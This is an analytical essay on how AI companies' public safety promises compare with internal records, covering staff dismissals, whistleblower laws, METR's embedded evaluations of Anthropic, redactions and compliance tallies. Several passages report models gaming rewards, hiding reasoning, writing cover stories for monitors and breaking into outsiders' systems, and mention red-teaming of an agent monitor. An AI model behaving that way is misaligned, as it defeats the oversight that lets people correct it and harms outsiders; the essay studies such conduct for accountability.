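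The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. The researchers wrote that they followed OpenAI's *norms*, under which the company had encouraged staff to disagree openly and consult independent safety groups, while OpenAI accused them of breaking its *policies*. Colleagues often tolerate conduct that a written rule forbids, and a company can begin enforcing such a rule without warning. The letter also says that Korbak "made every effort" to stay within the policies, which stops short of saying he did.

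In the commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch and two co-authors (2026) saw hypocrisy in the timing of the dismissals. On 12 September Altman had called employee-like access for independent evaluators "a great idea". Brockman then signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with an outside evaluator, and the dismissals followed two days later. Koch and the co-authors help AI whistleblowers, so they were not neutral. A company can sincerely offer evaluators formal access and still punish staff who give them more than it agreed to. But Balesni says OpenAI told him it had lost trust in him for "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". If that was the whole reason, OpenAI was punishing the kind of cooperation it had just promised. If he or a colleague sent out model designs, a careful company would have dismissed them too.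 Until somebody produces the messages, the dismissals are weak evidence of whether OpenAI was sincere.

The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, and not to use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR. It also asked the company not to make its models any harder to monitor while it still relies on monitoring for safety, and to publicly reaffirm that staff may raise concerns, with clear rules for working with outside groups.

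OpenAI met the first request, at least on paper, in November, when it announced agreements with METR and three other assessors. Those agreements make it less likely that OpenAI dismissed Korbak to get rid of METR. Its record on the second request was poor. Koch noted that OpenAI released Astra, which the company's own paper described as harder to monitor, two days after Pachocki said he wanted to prevent a race towards systems nobody can monitor.

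### What unnamed staff told Axios

On 24 November, Mills reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models. Some of her sources thought researchers would find a solution, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep the best models inside the companies. The sources described models that cheated to earn rewards, hid their reasoning, or wrote a "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

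Several employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared that their leaders would choose profit over safety. OpenAI and Anthropic did not deny the technical problems. OpenAI replied that it had adopted requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. It also objected that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", which is a fair point, since unreleased models had carried out the Hugging Face hack.

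They could hardly have done so, because their own leaders had already described most of them in public. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, wrote that AI development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Pachocki had called the monitoring of written reasoning "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". Altman called Pachocki's post proposing limits the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

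Staff and leaders disagreed about what to do. Some staff wanted to stop training, whereas Altman and Brockman wrote six days after the Axios report that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI". The staff also doubted their leaders' motives, which no leader was likely to endorse in public. The report did not show that either company privately believed anything about the danger that it publicly denied. A reader could have concluded from the leaders' own statements that building such models is reckless.

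### A named resignation

Jacob Coxon had said much the same under his own name. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and announced his resignation from Anthropic on 7 September. "Neither company is acting responsibly", he wrote. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had grasped it but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no competitor to be as careful.

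Nolan reported that two current Anthropic employees publicly backed parts of his account. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Marks's claim conflicts with what Mills's sources said about executives losing touch, unless the executives are worried but feel unable to stop.

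Hubinger and Marks risked displeasing their employer just before it sold shares to the public, so they probably believed what they wrote. Their openness reflects fairly well on Anthropic, because people leading its safety teams evidently felt able to say such things. But their opinions are weak evidence about whether Anthropic is more dangerous than its competitors. In a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group, the typical machine learning researcher already put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5%, or 10% when the question specified a loss of control.

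Coxon's resignation is less clearly a costly signal than Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. By refusing, Kokotajlo risked shares he had already earned. Coxon gave up a good job, but it isn't publicly known whether he also risked shares he had earned.

### How much the anonymous warnings prove

Mills had more than two dozen sources, but their number matters less than how independently they formed their views. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each source's fears are 1.2 times as likely at a reckless company as at a careful one. If 24 sources formed their views independently, the combined likelihood ratio would be 1.2^24 ≈ 80, which would raise a reader's belief that the company is reckless from 50% to about 99%. If they had attended the same meetings and amounted to only three independent views, the ratio would be 1.2^3 ≈ 1.7, which would raise that belief to only 63%.

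The lower figure is probably nearer the truth, because the sources were familiar with the same internal debates, some of them were outside the companies, and Mills was looking for people willing to discuss the problem. Signatures give a better idea of how widely staff share the concern. Korbak and colleagues report that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, though signing took less courage than talking to Axios because the companies themselves had come to endorse "pacing".

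Anonymity also hides the sources' motives. An employee with shares would normally lose money if the company held back its best product, which makes a warning from that employee more credible. But a story about models too powerful to release is flattering publicity for a company that sells AI. Other sources may have lost an argument about research priorities. Readers can't tell how many sources had each motive, or how many worked at each company.

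Above all, Mills's report quotes no internal document. Mills's sources mostly described fears and debates, whereas Meta's rulebook showed which answers the company had approved. The claim that executives would choose profit is a prediction. Documents could make it much stronger, for example a safety review that recommended holding a model back and an executive's order to release it anyway.

The researchers warned in their letter that the dismissals would make their former colleagues afraid to speak. Seven weeks later, two dozen people talked to a reporter anyway, though fear may have made them less willing to be named or to hand over documents.

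### Which speakers the law protects

Staff who reveal a danger have some legal protection, but mostly when they report it to the authorities. The table shows the main laws and one proposal as of December 2026.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees of advanced AI developers whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or certain colleagues with power to investigate |
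| California's general whistleblower law | Employees in any job | A suspected breach of the law | Government bodies, managers, or colleagues with power to investigate |
| Federal securities laws | Employees who report suspected violations | Fraud on investors, for example | The Securities and Exchange Commission; at listed companies, also managers and Congress |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a federal bill) | Employees and contractors who work on AI | Breaches of federal law, security lapses, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger | Federal officials, Congress or managers |
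| The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered the AI Act since August 2026 | People who learn of a breach through their work | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, the authorities and, in limited cases, the public |

Most of these laws apply only to suspected rule-breaking, which excludes many of the fears that staff described to Axios. No American law forbids a company to train a model faster than its researchers would like, or to give profit more weight than they would. SB 53 is broader because it also covers lawful conduct that creates a catastrophic risk, defined by the 50-person and $1 billion thresholds that Anthropic reused in its draft law. A tester who found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon could report it even if releasing the model was legal, but a general belief that the company is racing would probably not be specific enough. Senator Grassley's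 2025 federal bill has a similar test and would extend protection beyond California and beyond safety staff.

SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and forbids large developers to mislead people about whether they follow their published safety frameworks. Safety staff who see an internal record that contradicts such a statement can therefore take it to the attorney general, though the company has a defence if it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. The staff were worried about models used only inside the company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, applies to those models only in some cases.

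None of the American laws in the table protects talking to a journalist, so Mills's sources had good reason to withhold their names. The laws don't protect talking to METR either, because METR is a private group and not an authority. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak only for how he communicated with METR, SB 53 would probably not help him. The letter doesn't say that any of the three had made a report that the law protects.

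The EU directive allows people to go public if they reasonably believe the public faces an imminent danger, or if the authorities fail to act in time. But it works through the national laws of EU members, so a researcher in San Francisco can't count on it. That researcher's safest course is to report confidentially to an official, which may get a danger fixed but gives outsiders no new evidence about the company's promises.

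## Outside evaluators who see internal evidence

An outside evaluator can read a company's internal records without a leak. A leaker usually starts with a document that already looks bad, but an evaluator chooses questions within a scope the company has agreed to, often before knowing the answers. The evaluator's report can therefore confirm what the company said as well as contradict it.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report, which claimed that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the claim but thought that Anthropic's evidence didn't support it. Part of that evidence was an internal survey about how people used the model. METR judged the sample too small and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's report,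 but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests. A leaker probably wouldn't have reported one miscounted answer, and outsiders could not have learned from a leaked copy of the survey that the conclusion was probably right anyway.

Preparing for an evaluator can also reveal incidents the company has missed. In July 2026, after a search of about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into outsiders' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, staff gathering transcripts for METR noticed a batch the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It ran that search itself, partly with Claude, so METR's involvement doesn't confirm the result.

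### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic put this into practice on 15 October with *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff received company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can make METR remove certain sensitive findings but can't veto its reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators, such as SecureBio, which works on biological threats, get less access and less freedom to publish.

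METR had started on 12 August, a month before Amodei's public commitment. That counts slightly in Anthropic's favour, because a company that only wanted credit for the idea would have announced it first.

OpenAI took longer to act, although Altman had endorsed the idea in September. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; and Transluce and Goodfire, which study how models work inside. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. A delay could matter a good deal, because a warning about a model is much less useful once millions of people have been using it for three months.

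An employee of METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, had already spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. METR reported in October that the two had found several new weaknesses. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected the system in use, but METR has not verified this.

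### The October review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through *misalignment*, or pursuing aims their makers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training.

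This makes the reassurance temporary, because Anthropic is working to make its models more capable. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The reviewers read an internal version of the report that included examples Anthropic left out of the public one. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since describing how a monitor failed could help someone evade it. But people who read only the public version would have been too reassured.

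The public version was fairly candid in other ways. It admitted that unmonitored agents had once had unrestricted access to sensitive resources, which Mowshowitz discussed in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He gave Anthropic credit for disclosing things it didn't have to, provided that it hadn't left out the worst. METR's review shows that what Anthropic left out about monitoring was, on balance, worse than what it published, but not how much worse.

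This review was also fairly light, based only on the internal report. Under the older terms, Anthropic could have blocked it, but Anthropic removed nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. Allowing such a critical review reflects well on Anthropic, but the public may never learn of a review that a company blocks, so readers can't tell whether the published ones are typical. Anthropic gave up the veto in October, which removed that problem for METR's later work.

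### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's policy has an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Cotra (2026) explained in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if automated research is a plausible cause.

In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the internal version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one internal indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly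 two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence may have been accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it left out the doubt and so made Anthropic appear clearly below its own threshold. A company trying to deceive people would hardly have given the fuller version to reviewers who were going to publish. More likely, somebody shortened an awkward passage in a way that suited the company.

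METR then made its own estimate. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores into one number. Since October 2025 the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it.

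METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The numbers don't support a much stronger conclusion. METR acknowledged that the earlier rate may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent speed-up look larger than it was.

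Anthropic's own position moved quickly after that:

| Date in 2026 | Document | Position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | Not yet twice as fast |
| August | Internal version of the same report | Probably just under twice as fast, plausibly over |
| Early November | Anthropic's share prospectus | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's review and assessment | About twice as fast; the July models had plausibly crossed it |
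| 10 November | Amended prospectus | Anthropic has met it |

In the amended filing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not because of what it had observed from current models. It therefore agreed with METR that it had met the threshold, but did not concede that the August report had been wrong.

### Why a prospectus binds a company more than a blog post

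Before a company first sells shares to the American public, it has to file a registration statement, called an S-1, which includes the prospectus. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if the registration statement, when it took effect, misstated an important fact or left out one that investors needed. The company is liable even for an honest mistake. Its directors and the banks that sell the shares can avoid liability only by showing that they took reasonable care. Damages can reach the full price of the shares, and a wilful falsehood is a crime.

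A blog post carries much less legal risk. Someone who joined Anthropic because of a post about safety would struggle to sue over it. Fines for false statements under California's SB 53 are capped at $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company this size. Investors can also sue over a misleading post, but they then have to prove intent or recklessness.

Anthropic's statement about the threshold is partly a forecast, and it is harder to hold a company liable for a forecast or opinion than for a statement of fact. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion in a registration statement isn't false merely because it turns out to be wrong. The company is liable if it didn't hold the opinion, or if it hid facts about the basis for the opinion that would have changed how a reasonable investor understood it. This test is close to the one for whether a promise is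 sincere. If Anthropic's leaders had privately thought the threshold was years away, or had known that the company crossed it in July, the filing could expose the company to a very expensive lawsuit.

The law may also explain the change of wording. The federal appeals court that covers California has held, in cases against Alphabet and Facebook, that describing a risk as hypothetical can mislead investors if it has already come about. "May imminently meet" became legally risky once METR had published a finding that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold in July. The timing doesn't prove that METR's report caused the amendment, and Anthropic may have had new results. But an evaluator's published finding can give a company a legal reason to correct its securities filings, because investors could quote the finding in a lawsuit.

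Securities law constrains companies only in a limited way. It penalizes false statements, so a company that honestly describes a plan and later changes its mind has usually broken no rule. It also protects only investors and covers only facts that would matter to them. Lawyers respond by listing every danger they can think of, so a general warning in a prospectus is weak evidence that the company expects the danger to occur. A statement that the company has met a named threshold in its own policy is much more informative, though it isn't purely an admission against interest, because investors may like to hear that a company's research is speeding up.

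### Who pays and who can end the access

METR took no money from Anthropic for the November assessment, only free use of its models. This is a better arrangement than ordinary financial auditing, in which the company pays the auditor. METR had raised about $71 million in commitments from donors in the six months to August. Donors have biases too, and METR's presumably worry about AI more than most people do. If anything, that bias makes METR's findings of low risk a little more convincing.

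Personal ties are a bigger concern. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quoted METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He argued that accounting rules on independence would probably disqualify METR. During the November assessment, one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

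METR's published findings don't look lenient. Twice in 2026 it called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and then said the August report had understated the acceleration. Friendship might still affect what an evaluator thinks to suspect, and nobody can check that by reading the results.

Gyges also objected that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. A bank can't dismiss its government examiners, so Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors is too generous. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Ending the arrangement now would do some damage to Anthropic's reputation, because journalists would notice within days and quote Amodei's commitment. Anthropic could more easily narrow the arrangement's scope, just as it found it easier to amend its pledge to pause than to break it.

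METR planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached any conclusion. Outsiders wanted the same kind of figure from OpenAI after its 20% pledge and never got it. Anthropic may have wanted to keep the figure from competitors, so its decision to drop the check is weak evidence that the safety share is embarrassingly small. But people know about the decision only because METR was free to mention it.

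### What redaction hides

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could state its main conclusions freely, and could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It listed the kinds of evidence it had seen but couldn't describe, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

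Companies had redacted much less from earlier reviews. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, stated that, except where noted, they had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The subject probably explains most of the difference, since evidence of how fast a company is improving its models is also evidence of how it improves them. If Anthropic had mainly wanted to avoid embarrassment, it would have objected to the conclusions. But an outsider can't rule out that some of the redacted material was embarrassing as well as valuable.

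Redaction limits how far a report can move a careful reader, because the reader has to rely on the evaluator's judgement instead of the evidence. Suppose METR had an 80% chance of concluding that progress had doubled if it had, and a 20% chance if it hadn't. Its conclusion would then have a likelihood ratio of 4, which would move a reader from 50% to 80% and no further, however strong the hidden evidence was.

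METR also relied heavily on that judgement. It wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently. Lorica (2026) reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be METR's most alarming finding, and readers can't see the details of the bottlenecks.

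Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, had warned about this in September. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that nobody can develop safety standards that depend on opaque judgement. Financial auditors can give a verdict without publishing a company's books because accounting has settled rules. The study of whether people might lose control of AI has no settled methods, so other researchers need to see the evidence to judge the evaluators' methods. Her objection is a good reason to treat METR's conclusions as expert opinion rather than an audit, though it doesn't make them wrong.

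### Whether granting access is a costly signal

A company with something to hide should fear giving outside evaluators access more than a company without. Suppose a company would lose 20 units from a damaging finding, and an evaluator has a 15% chance of making one at a careful company and a 60% chance at a reckless one. The careful company's expected loss is 3 units and the reckless company's is 12. If granting access earns credibility worth 5 units, the careful company gains 2 overall and the reckless one loses 7, so only the careful company grants access.

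This can fail if companies can redact. If redactions prevent three-quarters of the damage to the reckless company, it expects to lose only 3 and grants access too. If they prevent half, it expects to lose 6 and still refuses. METR's right to disclose that a redaction was important matters a good deal, because it limits how much of that damage a company can prevent by redacting.

By the autumn of 2026, credibility probably mattered much more than usual. AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, Congress was considering new laws, and the White House accord made refusal easy to notice. OpenAI signed its agreements after all of this, so they are weak evidence of what it would have done without the pressure. Anthropic gave METR access earlier, but it too had just disclosed break-ins by its own models. Amodei did not include the METR arrangement in the list of nine costly decisions he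 published six days after announcing it.

A company's response to an unwelcome report is more informative than its first invitation to an evaluator. In May, METR told the public that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access, when it could have looked for a gentler reviewer. The November findings were more awkward because they contradicted the impression left by a public report just as the company was preparing to sell shares. Anthropic could respond in the same way by letting METR finish the check on computing power.

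## What the cases have in common and where they differ

METR told the public about Anthropic's private doubts three months after the company wrote them down, while Brockman's journal took eight years to become public. The table compares the eight cases, and its last column uses the four kinds of gap described earlier: a lie, a change of mind, disagreement among staff, and failure to deliver.

| Public claim | Internal evidence | How it came out | Delay | Company's response | Later confirmed | Kind of gap |
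|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: a non-profit can put everyone's interests first | Brockman's journal; founders' emails | Lawsuit | Eight years for the journal | Printed longer passages | The founders were discussing a for-profit by mid-2017 | Change of mind |
| OpenAI: an independent board oversees its chief executive | Sutskever's memo; Murati's testimony | Lawsuit | Two to two and a half years | Altman blamed "misunderstandings" | Microsoft's unapproved GPT-4 test | Possibly lies, but to colleagues |
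| OpenAI: a fifth of its computing power will go to controlling superintelligent AI | Refused requests for chips; exit contracts that silenced critics | Former and unnamed staff; leaked contracts | About ten months | Reinterpreted the pledge; dropped the contract terms | The contract terms, but not the team's share of chips | Failure to deliver |
| Meta: clear policies ban chatbots from sexualising children | Approved rulebook; staff messages | Leak; lawsuit | Two years for the messages, unknown for the rulebook | Called the passages "erroneous" and removed them | The rulebook was genuine | Possibly a lie about current rules |
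| Anthropic: democracies must lead on AI; it wants the same things as the administration | Two messages from Amodei to staff | Leaks | Five days for the March memo | Stood by one, apologised for the other's tone | Gulf funds invested; OpenAI rewrote terms he had criticised | Change of mind on Gulf money; no promise broken by the memo |
| Anthropic: it will pause if safeguards fall behind; developers should have to show that models are safe | Karnofsky's account of the pledge; draft federal law | Company announcement; leak | None for the pledge, unknown for the draft | Defended the change; disowned parts of the draft | The draft was genuine | Change of mind on the pledge; unclear for the draft |
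| OpenAI and Anthropic: they will slow down if necessary and let outsiders in | Dismissed researchers' letter; fears of unnamed staff | Open letter; press | About a week for the letter | Cited broken policies; did not deny the technical problems | OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors, but not the reason for the dismissals | Disagreement |
| Anthropic: AI has not yet doubled the pace of its research | A less certain internal version of the same report | Embedded evaluator | Three months | Said it had met its threshold | METR's estimate of about twice as fast | None of the four: it left out a doubt |

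None of these records proves that a company made a safety promise while secretly planning to break it. Meta came closest to lying, but about its existing rules rather than its future conduct. Whether it did lie depends on whether the people who described its policy to the public knew what the rulebook allowed. The false statements Altman allegedly made were to colleagues and directors, but they still bear on the public promise of independent oversight.

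The most common gap is a change of mind, so the date of the change matters. OpenAI's founders discussed a for-profit for about twenty months before announcing one. Anthropic's change is much harder to date, because nobody has published a memo or minutes showing when its leaders stopped expecting to pause. If they stopped expecting to a year before they withdrew the pledge, and kept citing it during that year, it would look much more like a lie.

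### Which disclosures were news

The exit agreements probably changed what a careful reader should believe more than anything else in the table. Because of them, the silence of former staff lost its value as evidence, and readers had to revise years of earlier conclusions as well as their view of one contract.

Meta's rulebook also revealed that the company had permitted some of its chatbots' bad behaviour with children. Journalists had already exposed the behaviour, but outsiders could assume that the safeguards had failed.

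Other disclosures mostly confirmed what people could already see. Anthropic announced its Qatari investor within two months of Amodei's message about Gulf money. The staff who spoke to Axios described dangers that their leaders had already written about publicly. Brockman's journal showed how early the founders' commitment had weakened, but OpenAI's for-profit arm had been public knowledge since 2019.

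Most of the surprises were arrangements, such as a contract clause, a training rule or a quarterly chip budget. Records of what leaders thought were less surprising, perhaps because these leaders give interviews and publish long essays, while companies rarely publish exit contracts. A court or journalist who can ask for only a few records would probably learn more from contracts and budgets than from diaries.

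### Documents, testimony and denials

The companies in the table disputed what the leaked documents meant, but none said that a document was fake. OpenAI and Meta complained about missing context, and Amodei apologised for his tone. Meta also played down the status of its chatbot rules by calling them "erroneous", and Amodei did the same with the federal text by saying it was not even a first draft of a bill.

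Outsiders can test some of these defences. A company that says it was quoted out of context can publish the surrounding pages, as OpenAI partly did. Outsiders can check a claim about a document's status by finding out who used it. Meta's trainers worked from the rulebook, and congressional offices received Anthropic's draft. An apology for tone concedes the least and is the hardest to test.

Companies were more willing to dispute the facts when the evidence was a person's account. OpenAI and the researchers it dismissed still disagree about what happened. Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4 in its tests in India. People also forget details, as Sutskever did about who had asked for his memo.

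Documents last better than testimony, but they prove only what somebody wrote. Sutskever's hearsay about a safety review became much stronger evidence once Murati testified. Brockman's journal also needed a witness to explain it, because the meaning of "steal the non-profit" isn't clear from the words alone.

### When exposure changed conduct

OpenAI dropped its exit terms within days of the leak. Meta deleted the passages about children after Reuters asked about them, and months later it withdrew its AI companions from teenagers. But exposure didn't lead OpenAI to give its safety team its chips, and Anthropic took the Gulf money as planned. The leak of Amodei's memo didn't lead to OpenAI's stronger Pentagon terms either, because OpenAI had already agreed to them.

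Cost seems to explain much of the difference. Meta could delete a paragraph, and OpenAI could drop an unused threat, for almost nothing. Keeping the computing pledge in full would have been expensive, and OpenAI reinterpreted it instead. Meta accepted expensive changes to Facebook and Instagram, but only when courts and nearly every state attorney general were involved. A quick, cheap correction is therefore weak evidence that a company cares about the problem, though it may still protect people.

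### Companies that rarely leak

OpenAI and Anthropic account for seven of the eight cases. This is weak evidence of how honest they are compared with their competitors, because more of their private conduct comes to light. One of OpenAI's co-founders sued it and obtained its records, reporters follow both companies closely, and employees of both argue about them in public under their own names.

When outsiders can rarely see a company's internal records, the absence of damning ones is almost no evidence that the company is sincere. Suppose, as in earlier examples, that a damning record exists with probability 0.6 at an insincere company and 0.2 at a sincere one. If half of such records come out, a reader who hears of none should go from 50% to 56% confidence that the company is sincere. If only 2% come out, the reader should stay at about 50%.

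The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most useful survey of the quieter companies. The institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index's July edition covers nine AI developers and uses evidence collected up to 3 June, including reports of leaks and of retaliation against staff.

The institute lists mostly employment disputes for Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. One engineer claims that Google unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its military AI work for Israel, which Google denies. Two other complaints concern managers' personal conduct, not AI safety. The institute found no leaked record of DeepMind's leaders discussing whether to keep a safety promise. Its reviewers nevertheless concluded from DeepMind's published policies that the company had effectively cancelled its commitment to pause. They also saw a gap between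 the public warnings of DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and Google's lack of cooperation on AI laws.

The main leak from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, concerned privacy. In July 2025 Business Insider published internal messages about "Project Skippy", in which xAI asked more than 200 employees to record their faces to help train its chatbot, Grok. A more relevant gap, between what xAI said and what it had done, emerged without a leak. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI was still describing itself in court as a benefit corporation in May 2025, before news came out that it had given up that status. It made this claim in the lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its founding structure. That may have been a lawyer's oversight, but it resembles some of the conduct that put OpenAI in the table.

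The institute found no reported leaks or whistleblowers at the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai. In Alibaba's best-known case, in 2021, the company dismissed a woman who had accused her manager of sexual assault, along with ten colleagues who had publicised her complaint. The case didn't involve AI, but the dismissals gave other employees a reason to keep quiet.

Chinese companies also make fewer voluntary promises, partly because the state sets many of the rules, including binding requirements for security assessments before release. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have published no safety frameworks of their own, so a leak has less to contradict. The same is true of Mistral, the French developer, whose leaders consistently play down the dangers of advanced AI. Mistral came last in the index, yet it may be among the more sincere companies, because it doesn't claim to be very worried.

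Meta has tried more openly to silence a critic. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, wrote a critical memoir, and Meta obtained an emergency ruling that stops her from promoting it or disparaging the company. She faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. OpenAI released most of its former staff from non-disparagement terms in 2024, so outsiders can now infer more from their silence than from that of former Meta staff.

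### Counting promises kept and broken

A tally that applies the same questions to every company avoids some of these problems. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this for the promises that the Biden administration obtained from AI developers in 2023. Sixteen companies eventually signed on to eight commitments, including testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights (the files that make up a trained model) from theft, and supporting research on risks to society.

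The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team discussed the disagreements. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%, and the average was 53%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero.

The index is broader and rates how safe a company's practices are. Seven outside experts read evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, and graded the companies in the areas they knew best. The institute then averaged their grades.

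| Company | Safety index, July 2026 (maximum 4.3) | Quality of whistleblowing policy (maximum 10) | White House promises, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 5.7 | 80% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 5.4 | 83% |
| Google | 2.01 | 5.6 | 77% |
| Meta | 1.32 | 4.7 | 67% |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.0 | Did not sign |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | 0.5 | Did not sign |
| xAI | 0.65 | 1.0 | Did not sign |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.0 | Did not sign |
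| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.5 | Did not sign |

Both tallies put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google ahead of Meta, but both also make it easier for a company to score well if it publishes more. Wang and colleagues deliberately counted only what the companies had published, not leaks or press reports. In the index, a zero for whistleblowing can mean that the institute found no information, not that staff have no protection. The evidence may also be shrinking, since Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that developers of large AI models became less transparent in 2025.

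Meta's case shows how much a tally of published material can miss. Wang and colleagues gave the company the point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection groups. They used evidence up to the end of 2024, the year Meta's staff were writing to each other about romantic chatbots for users under 18. The researchers consistently gave credit for a helpful step even if other conduct contradicted it. The point accurately records that step, but a parent would draw the wrong conclusion from it.

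OpenAI's result is more mixed. It came first even though it had closed its team on superintelligent AI in May 2024, after refusing to give the team chips. But the five indicators it missed included "Empower trust and safety teams", which required published evidence that such a team had adequate resources or authority. Only Google and the start-up Inflection earned that point. In this case, the lack of published evidence was a useful warning.

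A tally also can't easily show that a promise changed anything. Every company reported what its models could do, for instance, but each would probably have done so anyway to attract customers. Watermarking helps people recognise AI-made pictures and sound, and companies that made neither passed that part automatically.

The index uses press reports and lawsuits, so its reviewers could look beyond some of the published policies. They judged that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had worse records with whistleblowers than their policies suggested. The index's most important finding about promises is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Anthropic's withdrawal was therefore part of an industry-wide trend, although the company announced its change more openly than most would. Competition probably explains more of that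 trend than the character of any one chief executive does.

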